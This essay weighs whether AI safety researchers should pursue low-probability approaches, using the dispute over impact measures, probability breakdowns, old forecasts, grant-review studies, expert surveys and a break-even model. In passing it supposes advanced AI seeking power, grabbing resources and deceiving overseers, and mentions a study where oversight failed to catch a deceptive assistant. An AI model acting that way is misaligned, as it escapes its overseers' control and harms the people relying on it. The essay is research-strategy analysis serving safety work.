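# Is low-probability research worth a researcher's time? How widely AI safety should search

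## What the question is, shown by the dispute over impact measures

AI safety research aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. The gravest harm that researchers worry about is a catastrophe, up to human extinction, caused by a capable system that pursues something its makers did not want. Some researchers study how to give a system the right aims, a problem they call alignment. Others study how to check what a system is doing, or how to limit the damage if its aims turn out wrong. An approach is one line of work toward any of these goals. One approach is interpretability, in which researchers try to read what goes on inside a neural network. Another is debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. Researchers hope that debate will let the judge supervise systems that know more than the judge does.

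Nobody yet knows which approaches will work. The hardest cases involve systems stronger than any in use today, and a method that works on a weak system may fail on a strong one. Good tests are also scarce. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, an overview of safety research at Google DeepMind, Shah and Farquhar (2026) write that a project to evaluate alignment is usually either important or tractable, but not both. Researchers can easily automate audits of a model's behaviour, but it is unclear whether these audits are relevant to the gravest risks. A test that a deceptive model could not fool would be very important, but it looks very hard to build.

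So a researcher who joins the field has to bet on an approach. An approach's probability of usefulness is the chance that work on it will reduce the risk from AI, and a long shot is an approach whose chance is roughly a few per cent or less. Search breadth is the number of different approaches that a person or a field pursues, and search depth is the effort that goes into each. A field of a hundred researchers could put two people on each of fifty approaches, which would cover many long shots thinly, or twenty on each of five, which would get further on each approach but leave most long shots unexplored. The question is how low an approach's probability of usefulness can be before a person should decline to spend years on it, and how many long shots the field should pursue.

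### What an impact measure is

The dispute over impact measures is small, but the funder, the researcher and the critics all put their reasons on record. An impact measure is a number for how much an action changes the world. The designer subtracts it from the AI's score on its task, hoping for a system that does the job and leaves most other things alone. The approach is appealing because the measure only has to identify high-impact actions, so nobody has to write down everything people care about.

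Suppose a robot has to cross a room with a vase in the way. Going straight through scores 10 and breaks the vase, going around is slower and scores 9, and standing still scores 0. Say the measured impact is 5 for the straight route, 0.5 for the detour and 0 for standing still. The robot maximises V − μP, where V is the task score, P is the measured impact and μ is the strength of the penalty.

| Strength μ | Straight through | Around the vase | Standing still | What the robot does |
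|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.5 | 8.95 | 0 | breaks the vase |
| 1 | 5 | 8.5 | 0 | walks around |
| 20 | −90 | −1 | 0 | nothing |

Only the middle setting gives a robot that anyone would want. *Low impact agency* (2023), a review of the subject, treats finding this balance as an open problem even for a designer who has a correct P.

Finding a correct P is a problem of its own. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) considered a penalty on the agent's influence over its surroundings and pointed out that a naive version could backfire: the agent might smash the vase at once, so as to be rid of the option of breaking it later. In 2018 Alex Turner, then a doctoral student in computer science, proposed a different measure in *Towards a New Impact Measure*. Existing work mostly asked how far an action changed the state of the world. Turner asked how far it changed what the agent could still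 achieve, and named the method attainable utility preservation, or AUP. The designer picks a set of other goals, which can even be random. For each goal i the agent estimates Q_i, how well it could do on that goal after the action, and compares this with how well it could do after doing nothing:

P(action) = the average over all i of |Q_i(action) − Q_i(nothing)|

Painting some cars pink hardly changes what else the agent could do, so P stays small, but filling the universe with pink cars uses up the resources for everything else and makes P enormous. Because P uses the absolute value of the difference, gains count as well as losses. An agent that seizes money or computing power becomes better at nearly every goal, which also raises P. Many alignment researchers fear this kind of power-seeking most, so a measure that seemed to catch it drew attention.

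### The grant and the doubts

In early 2019 Turner applied to the Long-Term Future Fund, a grant-making fund in the effective altruism movement, for money to spend more time on alignment research. The fund's write-up of that round, *April 2019* (2019), lists $30,000 for Turner out of about $875,000 for 21 recipients. Oliver Habryka, the fund manager who wrote up the grant, thought work on impact measures was very unlikely to lead to much concrete progress on the core problems of alignment, and had spoken to other researchers who agreed.

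Habryka recommended the grant anyway, for two reasons. First, he admired how Turner worked: Turner had read a pile of mathematics textbooks, started on open problems before feeling fully prepared, asked for criticism early and soon produced new results. Habryka asked readers to take the grant as an endorsement of that process only. Second, he admitted that he had not studied the field closely enough to put much weight on his own doubts, and several researchers he trusted were excited about impact measures. Without their enthusiasm, he wrote, he would probably not have recommended the grant, or at least not one so large. The note is therefore weaker evidence for "fund good people whatever they work on" than it first appears, because he was partly deferring to people who rated the approach higher.

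Turner responded by publicly asking for the reasons behind the pessimism, and said he would reply only to clarify. He distinguished two ways the work could fail to help. The problem of measuring impact might be intractable, or researchers might solve it completely and find the solution useless.

Both kinds of doubt appeared in the answers. Daniel Filan argued that switching on any computer that does something important will change the weather, who meets whom, and therefore which children are born. An impact measure has to ignore most of these effects and count only the ones people care about. Filan suspected that telling them apart would take about as much human input as teaching the AI human values directly, in which case the impact measure would be unnecessary. Victoria Krakovna, who had worked on a rival measure, ranked similar worries near the top of her list. She proposed testing the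 methods in Atari games instead of tiny grid worlds, as the most informative way to learn whether the worries were fatal.

Turner himself had already made most of the case that a solution would not help, in a list he wrote in five minutes. Safety measures take time and computing power, so competing developers are tempted to skip them. If impact penalties were the only safeguard on powerful AI, the first developer to set the penalty too low would cause a catastrophe for everyone. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, had described a future in which people lose control of the world over months or years while relying on AI to keep up, and it is hard to say which single action in that story has too much impact.

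An approach can be a long shot even when neither doubt alone makes it look hopeless, because it has to overcome both and the chances multiply. If researchers have a one in five chance of solving the problem, and a solution has a one in ten chance of reducing the risk, the approach has a one in fifty chance of success.

### Shlegeris, Shah and Turner's reply

The argument came up again in April 2020, when Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, reviewed two years of alignment research on a podcast. Shlegeris was pessimistic about all work on impact measures. He expected a capable system to either find a way around any definition of impact or become useless. He also objected that the methods needed access to the AI's goals and its picture of the world, and that a designer with that access would already have solved most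 of the other problems and would no longer need the penalty.

Shah was less sure. He granted that a perfectly optimal agent could get around a penalty. In practice, however, grabbing power seemed to him quite different from ordinary work such as running a company, and he would not have been shocked if a measure could separate the two. He thought the field had got further than people expected. But he agreed that the idea did not address the underlying problem, and he wondered whether he and Shlegeris held the same odds and Shlegeris just stated them more strongly.

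In a written comment, Turner conceded most of the critics' case. He saw no good story for how impact measures would scale to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human abilities. He still thought the research was promising because he was excited by deconfusion, research that aims at clearer concepts and not directly at a usable method. The usual example is infinity, which a student today can reason about soundly because people have since clarified the concepts that confused the best mathematicians of 1700. Turner said that work on AUP kept producing surprises of this sort: experimental results that nobody had predicted, and a mathematical account of why so many different goals give an agent reason to seek power. He added that he might change direction after finishing his doctorate in about two years.

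In the same conversation, Shlegeris separated the two judgments when discussing value learning, an approach that tries to have an AI infer what people want, often from what they do. He thought the ambitious version, in which a system learns human values and then acts on them at large scale, was very unlikely to work. But he was glad that others studied it, because it might turn out to be solvable and much of the engineering would also serve modest uses, such as learning someone's taste in music.

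### What became of impact measures

Interest in the approach lasted a few years after the podcast. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) reviewed the choices a designer has to make (what to compare an action with, how to measure the difference, how strong to make the penalty). It found fundamental problems that no current method addressed, but still judged the idea promising. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) described itself as a very small contribution to building low-impact AI, and said that most of the work lay in understanding how trained systems generalise.

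By then Turner had turned against the project. In *Looking back on my alignment PhD*, from 2022, he called AUP "pointless for AGI alignment", though he still marvelled that protecting an agent's ability to pursue one random goal could make it cautious in complicated environments. He wished he had stopped much earlier, and thought he had kept going because the problems were comfortable and clearly defined, and proving one more theorem felt good. He had also lost much of his faith in the deconfusion. He found it implausible that a history of the field would say alignment might have gone unsolved without his theory of power-seeking. A commenter who had also stopped working on impact measures disagreed, saying that others might yet build on the theory and that a formal paper had already helped to explain the danger to machine-learning researchers. Turner's doubts have grown since. In October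 2024 he wrote that he sometimes imagined retracting the main power-seeking paper, because it could mislead people about what training produces. In *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology* he argues that the available plans and what they require depend on the world, but which plan an AI chooses depends on how that particular AI makes decisions.

The technology had also changed. Turner had expected AI to develop slowly through robots and game-playing agents, but it developed through language models. A robot that runs on a language model may knock over a vase out of clumsiness, but Turner finds it hard to imagine one that knows its owner wants a clean room and smashes the vase to finish faster.

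As of 2026, impact measures are a marginal research area, but some work continues. Turner is a research scientist at Google DeepMind, but impact measures are not among the research areas that Shah and Farquhar describe for the company's AGI safety team, which include monitoring a model's written reasoning, interpretability and debate. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), however, builds directly on AUP. It lets the designer use any scoring function in place of the Q_i, and it adjusts the strength of the penalty as the system runs, with formal guarantees on how often the system oversteps. This partly addresses the problem in the table above. Engineers also pursue the same goal with simpler methods. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) lists guards outside a language model that block actions that are hard to reverse, or grant each action only the permissions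 it needs.

Habryka's forecast has held up so far, and Turner's testimony is the main evidence for it. That does not make the grant a mistake, because someone who gave impact measures a 2% chance of success and someone who gave them 20% would both have expected them to fail.

### Three questions that come apart

Much of the dispute seems to come from people answering different questions. By 2020, Habryka, Shlegeris and Turner had similar views on whether impact measures would restrain an advanced AI, and Shah was only a little more hopeful.

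Whether Turner should work on impact measures is a separate question. Habryka based his answer on how Turner did research and on the excitement of researchers he trusted, while Turner based his on the insights he kept getting. Turner later regretted missing the best other use of those years, but a low probability of success did not put him off. In the same retrospective, he gave about a 5% chance that a new theory Quintin Pope had brought to him marked a direct and fairly short path to solving alignment, and he thought that was ample reason to risk looking silly by promoting it. A small chance can justify the work if success would be worth enough and the alternatives are worth little, so each researcher faces a break-even probability.

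Another question is whether anyone should do the work. Shlegeris said yes for value learning, which is consistent with his expecting it to fail and working on other things himself. But answering yes still has a downside. Habryka wrote that if nobody he trusted had vouched for impact measures, he would have worried that the grant would draw attention away from more promising approaches and bring dubious philosophical assumptions into the field.

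## What a probability of usefulness measures and how well it can be estimated

The one-in-fifty chance in the earlier example is the chance that researchers solve the problem multiplied by the chance that the solution reduces the risk. A more careful estimate needs at least five numbers. The table shows them for debate between AI systems. The 50% figures are there only to keep the arithmetic simple.

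| Factor | What has to happen | Chance, given the rows above | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved | Researchers find rules under which the honest debater reliably wins | 50% | 50% |
| In time | They find them before anyone builds systems too capable to check in other ways | 50% | 25% |
| Relevant | The worst harm would have come from AI work that people could not judge unaided | 50% | 12.5% |
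| Adopted | Developers pay for the extra computation and the human judges | 50% | 6.3% |
| Not supplied anyway | Nobody else would have done the same work soon enough | 50% | 3.1% |

Even odds at every step leave a final probability of only 3%. The first four rows are about the approach and give a 6% chance that debate will help. Adding the last row, which is about the people doing the work, lowers this to a 3% chance that a particular researcher's work on debate will matter. Two researchers can therefore quote different numbers without disagreeing.

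A person who gives debate a 50% chance of being "solved" might mean a theorem, a laboratory result or a method that works on a commercial system, and these deserve very different probabilities. The original case for debate came from complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are to compute. Given enough rounds, a judge who can only check simple arguments could in principle confirm the answer to any problem in a class called PSPACE, which covers everything a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that any theory of oversight should centre on learning, though it grants that it is tempting to conclude from this result that people could supervise systems able to solve such problems. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review, describes the evidence for debate as mainly theoretical, with little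 testing at scale.

### Where the multiplication goes wrong

The product is correct only if each chance takes the rows above it as given. People often judge each row on its own, which fails when the factors share a cause. Suppose there are even odds that future AI will resemble today's language models, and that this would suit debate. If it does, each of the five factors has a 90% chance, and if it does not, each has a 10% chance. Taken singly, every factor still looks like 50%. But the chance of all five together is

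½ × 0.9⁵ + ½ × 0.1⁵ ≈ 30%,

which is almost ten times the figure in the table. With a milder contrast of 70% and 30% it is about 8.5%.

Dependence between the factors can also lower the true probability. If a problem is easy, a team will probably solve it, but so will somebody else. Suppose a problem is equally likely to be easy or hard. If it is easy, the team has a 90% chance of solving it, and there is a 10% chance that nobody else would have. If it is hard, those chances are 10% and 90%. Each factor is 50% overall, so multiplying them gives 25%, but the true chance that the team solves something nobody else would have solved is 9%.

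The table also follows only one route to usefulness. Work on debate might also help by showing which arguments mislead human judges. If an approach has three independent routes and each has a 3.1% chance, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.969³, or about 9%. The estimate also depends on how many steps the plan is divided into. Ten steps at 80% each give 11%, so a critic can make almost any plan look hopeless by dividing it into enough steps, unless they give the easy ones a high probability, such as 98%.

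For these reasons, the breakdown is better for showing where two people disagree than for producing a final figure. For example, one objection to impact measures is that a designer who could install one would no longer need it, which is a doubt about relevance. Another is that competing developers would skip them, which is a doubt about adoption. More research might settle one of these objections without affecting the other.

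### What one number leaves out

A probability of usefulness doesn't distinguish between degrees of success or show how much work the estimate assumes. A 3% chance of success with two people working for two years is much better than a 3% chance with a hundred people working for a decade.

Partial success is common in research. Debate might work for questions of fact but not questions of judgment, and a developer could still use it for questions of fact. A failed approach can also have useful by-products. Turner's theory of power-seeking, for example, grew out of a method that he later judged useless for its purpose. Researchers also keep the skills they developed while working on an approach that failed.

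Negative results can be valuable if people publish them, because other teams can weigh them before spending their own time on the same method. Sparse autoencoders, which were one of the most popular tools in interpretability, split a neural network's internal activity into many parts, in the hope that each part stands for something a person can name. In an update listed in *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported negative results for sparse autoencoders on practical tasks and gave them a lower priority.

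A fuller estimate adds up the value of every outcome, weighted by its probability. Suppose that complete success is worth 100 units and has a 3% chance, a useful by-product is worth 10 and has a 20% chance, and an informative failure is worth 2 and has a 30% chance. The total is 3 + 2 + 0.6 = 5.6, and nearly half of it comes from outcomes that would be failures in the table. But this arithmetic is easy to misuse. Almost any competent project produces skills and by-products, so they are a reason to choose a long shot only if it would produce more of them than the researcher's alternative project.

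### Productive mistakes

Adam Shimi, then a researcher at the AI safety company Conjecture, thought research normally advances through by-products. In Conjecture's *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers*, he wrote that he would not bet on any current proposal for alignment, but that the field was still making progress. Copernicus's sun-centred model did not at first predict the planets' positions any better than the older earth-centred one. Chemists worked out the formulas of basic molecules by combining several approaches, each of which gave part of the answer. Shimi took the idea of productive mistakes from the mathematician Goro Shimura, who said his friend Yutaka Taniyama had a gift for making mistakes in the right direction. Shimura and Taniyama's joint conjecture was later key to proving Fermat's last theorem.

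Shimi then went through the approaches of his day, giving a reservation about each and something it had done well. He suspected that Turner's theorems on power-seeking missed something about how an agent spends power, but thought that formalizing the idea had made such gaps easier to see. He wanted more work on all of the approaches. He also wanted variety among researchers, because each way of looking at a problem eventually stops producing new evidence. He described Einstein as a weaker mathematician than Poincaré but better at noticing what known physics already implied.

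A commenter who agreed with most of this argued that the strange ideas in Shimi's examples ended up solving some important problem, whereas safety researchers need one that solves the problem they set out to solve. The commenter added that plenty of ideas that looked like garbage really were garbage, and asked whether the good ones had anything in common that people could have recognised at the time. Another commenter pointed out that some problems have no solution. For example, mathematicians proved that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots solves equations of the fifth degree, which gave people a reason to stop looking for one. Shimi later said he was open to arguments of this kind about alignment.

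The objection weakens Shimi's argument but does not defeat it. The contributions he lists are all to alignment, so he is not counting discoveries in unrelated fields. But he does not say how likely a typical mistake is to be productive, and readers cannot estimate that probability from his examples because he chose only successes.

Shlegeris and Shah ran into the same difficulty on their 2020 podcast when they discussed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's hope of working out what optimisation is. The institute hoped this would let people build a goal-directed system deliberately instead of creating one by accident during training. Shlegeris passed on the optimistic argument that small groups have occasionally solved conceptual problems that looked just as hopeless, such as putting mathematics on firm foundations. Shah replied that there were probably many similar attempts that nobody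 has heard of because they failed. Ten remembered successes could mean a success rate of one in two or one in two hundred, depending on how many failures went unrecorded. Shlegeris's examples do show that the rate is above zero, which matters if someone dismisses an approach because they think problems like this never get solved.

### Two forecasts from 2020

The same conversation contains forecasts that are now old enough to check. One concerned factored cognition, the hypothesis that people can split any task that matters into easier subtasks, and keep splitting those until a person could do each piece in a day or even a few minutes. Shah said that debate and two related approaches depend on this hypothesis. In iterated amplification, an AI answers a hard question by splitting it up and answering the parts, then trains to give the combined answer directly, and repeats the process with harder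 questions. In recursive reward modelling, people use AI helpers trained on easy tasks to judge AI work on harder ones.

Intuitively, the mathematician Ramanujan counts against the hypothesis, because he seemed to reach answers instantly, without being able to break them into steps. In its favor, the subtasks can include questions about how to approach the task, and the tree of subtasks can be far larger than all the people on earth could carry out, because the training only has to approximate it. Shlegeris gave the hypothesis a 30 to 50% chance of basically working out. Shah found that reasonable, and said that after a day of thought he could imagine arriving at anything from 20 to 80%. If each of the five factors in the table could fall anywhere in that wider range, their product could be anywhere from 0.03% to 33%.

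More than six years later, the question is still open. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) credits the idea with an early success, a 2021 project in which models summarised whole books piece by piece, but says that tests of this family of methods remain limited. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes an experiment in which delegating subtasks helped with factual questions and reading comprehension but failed completely at detecting deception. The subtasks captured what a conversation was about but not whether the AI assistant was behaving suspiciously. That is a bad sign, because deception is among the things overseers most need to detect, though another way of splitting the task might work better. The forecast is hard to score because some tasks split well and at least one has not, and it is unclear how many must do so for the idea to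 count as "basically working out".

The other forecast was about image classifiers, programs that label pictures. Someone can alter a photograph of a panda so slightly that no person notices, and the classifier will call it a gibbon with 99% confidence. Shah predicted that this weakness would mostly go away as developers used more data and bigger networks. Shlegeris guessed that larger models, training on altered images and a couple of other clever ideas would produce robust classifiers in 5 or 10 years at the latest (between 2025 and 2030).

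The problem has not gone away yet. *VanillaBench* (2026) compared classifiers built to resist such attacks. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, they labelled 26 to 64% of images correctly under attack, even though the attacker could change each pixel by only about 4 steps on a scale of 255. The protection also lowered their accuracy on unaltered images to between 50 and 84%, compared with about 94% for the best ordinary model. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, 2025) tested something closer to Shah's reasoning, using 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. The attacks were mostly cruder, such as covering part of a picture or changing its style. Ten times more data cut the attacks' success rate by only 3.2% on average, and a model ten times larger cut it by only 13.4%. Shah's prediction looks wrong so far.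 Shlegeris's did not come true by its earlier date, but it still could by its later one, 2030.

Both men were too optimistic, at least about the speed. Shlegeris had earlier been too pessimistic. He said that amplification and debate were better ideas than he had expected anyone to find, and took this as evidence against his ability to judge how hard safety problems are. He was more accurate in thinking it very likely that developers would train systems by reward and state the goal in a sentence of English, which is close to how people direct AI agents today.

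A few cases like these cannot show whether someone's probabilities are accurate, and even a long record is weak evidence when the probabilities are low. Suppose a forecaster gives 20 separate approaches a 3% chance each and all 20 fail. This would happen 54% of the time if 3% was right, and 12% of the time if the true figure was 10%. Twenty failures therefore do not rule out that the forecaster was too pessimistic by a factor of three. Safety research also has very few approaches whose outcome everyone agrees on.

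### What grant reviewers can predict

Medical research offers a much larger record. In 2015 the economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha published a study of 137,215 grants that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded between 1980 and 2008. Panels of scientists had ranked each application against the others they reviewed, on a scale from 0 (best) to 100. Li and Agha compared these ranks with the papers, citations and patents that followed. They compared applicants with similar publications, experience, past grants and institutions to see whether reviewers knew anything beyond the applicant's reputation.

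The reviewers' rankings did help predict results. A rank about 10 points worse was associated with 7% fewer papers, 15% fewer citations and 14% fewer patents. The link was stronger for the most influential work, with 22% fewer papers among the 0.1% most cited of their year. This counts against the common complaint that reviewers reject risky ideas with great potential. Reviewers seemed unable to identify the work that would end up least cited.

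*NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) reanalysed the 102,740 grants ranked 20 or better, because applications below that level now rarely win funding. Among these grants, rank explained about 1% of the variation in citations. If one grant is picked at random from the more cited half and one from the less cited half, the more cited grant has the better rank about 54% of the time, while chance would give 50%. Of the grants with a perfect rank of 0, 17% produced no citations. Fang and colleagues suggested that reviewers identify the top fifth of applications and that the agency then choose among them by lottery.

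The two analyses are compatible, because an average difference can be real and still be nearly useless for choosing between two good proposals. Neither fully tests how well scores predict success, because the rejected applications never got the chance to succeed. *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores* (Lindner and Nakamura, 2015) adds that the NIH does not choose at random when it funds an application with a worse score, and that it negotiates with applicants to fix problems the reviewers found. The score therefore describes a somewhat different project from the one scientists carry out.

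How an agency combines its reviewers' ratings also matters. Four reviewers who all give a proposal 3 out of 5 produce the same average as two who give it 5 and two who give it 1. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023) point out in *Choose Your Moments* that funding agencies usually use the simple average, and that novel ideas win funding less often because they are less likely to get consistently high ratings. Low-probability research in AI safety would probably divide reviewers in the same way.

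The medical reviewers also had an easier job, because they were judging familiar kinds of projects in established fields, where citations arrive within a few years. Nobody can yet observe whether a piece of safety research prevented a catastrophe, so safety researchers get much less feedback on their guesses. They probably can't reliably tell an approach with a 2% chance of being useful from one with a 5% chance.

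### What safety researchers say about each other's approaches

The most detailed survey is *Expert Survey* by O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025). They invited 515 researchers to rate up to 105 areas of technical work on AI safety and security, and 53 took part between December 2024 and March 2025. Respondents rated only areas they knew, on a scale from 1 to 5. For importance, they rated how strongly they agreed that solving an area's core problems and putting the solutions to use would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm. For tractability, they rated how strongly they agreed that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

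The table shows two areas on which the experts largely agreed and two on which they did not. The spread is the standard deviation, which is roughly how far a typical rating lies from the average. On a scale of 1 to 5, it can hardly exceed 2, and it reaches 2 only if half the experts answer 1 and the other half answer 5.

| Area | Experts | Importance (spread) | Tractability (spread) |
|---|---|---|---|
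| Monitoring AI agents | 9 | 4.67 (0.7) | 4.22 (0.7) |
| Finding hidden capabilities | 16 | 4.38 (0.6) | 4.25 (0.4) |
| Building verifiable and robust AI designs | 12 | 3.92 (1.6) | 3.33 (1.7) |
| Feature and circuit analysis | 6–7 | 3.43 (1.7) | 3.17 (1.5) |

The five areas with the most agreement all involve evaluating, monitoring or detecting something. Experts disagreed most about work that tries to make systems safe. Feature and circuit analysis, which traces how a network computes its answers, is a central part of mechanistic interpretability, and the few experts who rated it disagreed almost as much as the scale allows. Debate received 4.1 for importance and 3.5 for tractability from ten experts, iterated amplification 4.0 and 3.2 from nine, and recursive reward modelling 3.2 and 3.1. These ratings differ even though all three methods are based on factored cognition.

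These ratings differ considerably from probabilities of usefulness. Experts rated importance on the assumption that researchers had solved the problem and developers had adopted the solution, which removes two of the five factors. The importance question also covers any harm above 100 deaths or $10 billion, while most long shots are motivated by far larger catastrophes. The tractability question puts research that needs more than two years at a disadvantage, as O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge. An expert who gives an approach a 2% chance and one who gives it 20% might both tick "disagree". The highest-ranked area, forecasting which abilities will emerge as models grow, is ranked on the ratings of three or four people.

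AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* reports that alignment researchers were impressively accurate at predicting the community's views on how promising different approaches are. The same researchers generally doubted that current work was on track to solve alignment, or that it covered the range of plausible approaches well. Predicting which approaches colleagues favor is a different skill from predicting which will work, and only the first kind of prediction can be checked today.

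Experts can also disagree about a popular research area. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. They were most excited about mechanistic interpretability, tests of a model's behaviour from the outside, and research on governance. About a year later, experts in the larger survey were sharply divided over feature and circuit analysis, which is part of mechanistic interpretability. A few of McLean's interviewees objected to the exercise because they thought people in AI safety already spend too much time working out how their research would help.

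## How high the probability must be for one researcher

How likely a long shot must be to succeed depends on the best other work the same researcher could do, so no fixed cut-off, such as 1% or 5%, suits everyone. The value of that other work is its marginal value, the difference one more person would make to it. A researcher who would otherwise be the 151st person on a popular approach gives up little by pursuing a long shot, because the other 150 will probably find whatever there is to find. A researcher who could be the first to work on a promising approach gives up a great deal, and needs a much better long shot to justify it.

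### The break-even probability

In a simple model, one approach leads the field. The approach is sound if enough work on it would produce a method that prevents the catastrophe, and p is the chance that it is sound. If it is, n researchers find the method with probability 1 − e^(−kn), where e is about 2.718 and k measures how productive each researcher is. With k = 0.02, that probability is about 2% for one researcher, 63% for 50 and 95% for 150. An unsound approach produces nothing, however many people work on it.

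Nobody has yet worked on the long shot, which is sound with probability q. The model also assumes that one success is enough, that the two approaches are sound or unsound independently of each other, and that k is the same for both.

A newcomer to the leading approach changes the outcome only if the approach is sound, the n others fail and the newcomer succeeds. The chance of this is

p · e^(−kn) · (1 − e^(−k))

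A newcomer to the long shot changes the outcome only if the long shot is sound, the newcomer succeeds and the leading approach has not already delivered. The chance of that is

q · (1 − e^(−k)) · (1 − p(1 − e^(−kn)))

The two choices are equally good when these are equal. The factor (1 − e^(−k)) cancels, which leaves

break-even q = p·e^(−kn) / (1 − p(1 − e^(−kn)))

The table works this out for a leading approach with a 30% chance of being sound and k = 0.02.

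| Researchers already on the leading approach | kn | Chance that they succeed | Chance that one more makes the difference | Break-even q for the long shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 0.59% | 30% |
| 50 | 1 | 19% | 0.22% | 13.6% |
| 100 | 2 | 26% | 0.08% | 5.5% |
| 150 | 3 | 28.5% | 0.03% | 2.1% |

The formula for q also gives the probability that the leading approach is sound after n researchers have tried it and failed. The economist Nicholas Wu (2026), in *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, uses the same expression for a problem-solver's confidence in an approach after a period of fruitless work. The formulas match because an extra researcher only matters if everyone else fails. So a newcomer should judge the leading approach as if everyone working on it had already failed. If that would lower its probability from 30% to 2%, a 3% long shot is the better choice today, even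 though no one has failed yet.

The number n is easy to underestimate because it should include everyone who will work on the leading approach before the answer is needed, not just the people working on it now. If a researcher takes a job on that approach that would otherwise have gone to someone equally good, the number of people working on it stays the same, and even research that is very unlikely to succeed might do more good.

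### How far the answer depends on the assumptions

The assumption that the approaches are independent matters most. Debate and iterated amplification, for example, both depend on factored cognition, so they may well fail together. In the extreme case, a long shot can be sound only if the leading approach is also sound. Its break-even probability is then 30%, however crowded the leading approach is. It can never be the better choice, because it can't be more likely to be sound than the leading approach. In the opposite extreme, a long shot can be sound only if the leading approach is not, and its break-even probability is 1.5% when kn = 3. Crowding elsewhere is therefore a good reason to pick an approach only if it could work where the popular one fails, which a variant of the popular one is unlikely to do.

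The assumption that one success is enough matters less. If a second method were worth as much as the first, perhaps because developers would use both as separate layers of protection, the break-even probability at kn = 3 would fall from 2.1% to 1.5%.

Researchers also don't know k. Wu points out that a failure is ambiguous, because the approach may be bad or the problem may be hard. Suppose 100 researchers are on the leading approach, and the problem is equally likely to be easy (kn = 3) or ten times harder (kn = 0.3). The break-even would be 2.1% if they knew the problem was easy and 24% if they knew it was hard. With even odds it is 4.6%, much closer to the easy case, because an extra person can achieve more when the problem is easy.

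### Personal fit and unequal stakes

Researchers differ in ability, but the model treats them as interchangeable. If a particular person is three times as likely to succeed on the long shot as on the leading approach, if both are sound, the break-even probability falls from 2.1% to 0.7%. Only the comparison between that person's own options matters, so a researcher who is three times as good as their colleagues at everything has the same break-even as those colleagues.

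A commenter on *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, a 2022 essay, thought it would be surprising if one person's fit varied by a factor of 100 between fields, even though many people choose careers on strong intuitions about fit. One researcher may well be 100 times as productive as another in the same field, but that is weak evidence about how much either would gain by switching fields.

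Fit can also count against the long shot. A lone researcher has no supervisor who knows the subject, no shared tools and few people to point out mistakes. If this halves the chance of success, the break-even probability doubles to 4.2%. Some approaches also need a team before they produce anything. Someone new to research will not know their fit yet. If a few people make most of the progress, a newcomer's expected contribution is well above the typical researcher's, because the newcomer might be one of the few. The first years of work then give better evidence of fit.

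Approaches also differ in what success would be worth. Suppose the leading approach could remove at most a fifth of the risk, because it would stop working on very capable systems, while the long shot could remove all of it. At kn = 3, the break-even probability drops to about 0.3%. People often defend ambitious theoretical work with this argument. The argument is legitimate, but it also makes almost any long shot easy to defend, because nobody can measure the fraction of the risk that an unfinished method would remove.

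### Average value and marginal value

In the table, 150 researchers have a 28.5% chance of success between them, an average of 0.19 percentage points each. The next researcher adds only 0.03 points, about a sixth as much. Estimating the value of a career in AI safety from the average, as people are tempted to do, would therefore overstate it.

One estimate published online contains this mistake. It starts from a 10% chance that the alignment community would avert disaster in the scenarios where the work mattered, and divides that by the expected number of researchers. A reader objected in the comments that 500 people would have much more than half the chance that 1,000 people would. The author agreed and added a correction, an exponential curve whose steepness depends on how much halving the community would reduce its chance of success.

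An additional researcher can add much less to the chance of success than the average researcher does. Suppose 1,000 researchers have a 10% chance of succeeding and 500 would have had a 7.5% chance. The average contribution is 1 in 10,000 per person. If the chance follows an exponential curve that starts at zero, passes through those two points and levels off, the next person adds only about 1 in 36,000.

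The reader had suggested a different curve, on which every doubling of total effort removes the same share of the risk. If each doubling adds 2.5 percentage points to the chance of success, which fits the same two points as the earlier model, the next person raises that chance by about 1 in 28,000. The two models give nearly the same result here, but they diverge as a field grows. Going from 100 to 200 researchers divides the value of the next one by more than seven in the earlier model, but only by two if every doubling is worth the same.

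### Problems of unknown difficulty

Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, made the case for counting in doublings in a series of essays in 2014 and 2015. He considered problems that someone has to solve only once, such as building an economical fusion reactor or writing down a concrete description of human values. Each has a difficulty D, the amount of resources needed to solve it, and spending less than D achieves nothing. For many such problems, nobody knows D even to the nearest factor of ten. His rough test for this ignorance was that no range from X to 10X holds more than 30% of the probability for D.

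If none does, a reasonable approximation spreads the probability evenly over a logarithmic scale, from x, the least effort that might be enough, to y, the most that might be needed. Then

chance of success by the time total effort reaches z = ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose a problem might take anywhere from 10 to 100,000 researcher-years. Every doubling of effort within that range adds the same 7.5% to the chance of success, whether it is from 10 years to 20 or from 10,000 to 20,000. After z researcher-years without success, the chance that the next one solves the problem is 1 / (z · ln(y/z)). That is about 1 in 700 after 100 years of work and 1 in 4,600 after 1,000.

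The exponential curve assumes that k is known, so it suits an approach whose difficulty people understand. If k could lie anywhere across several orders of magnitude, averaging k·e^(−kn) over the possibilities gives roughly a constant divided by n, which is the logarithmic pattern again. The logarithmic curve therefore suits an approach whose difficulty people can barely guess.

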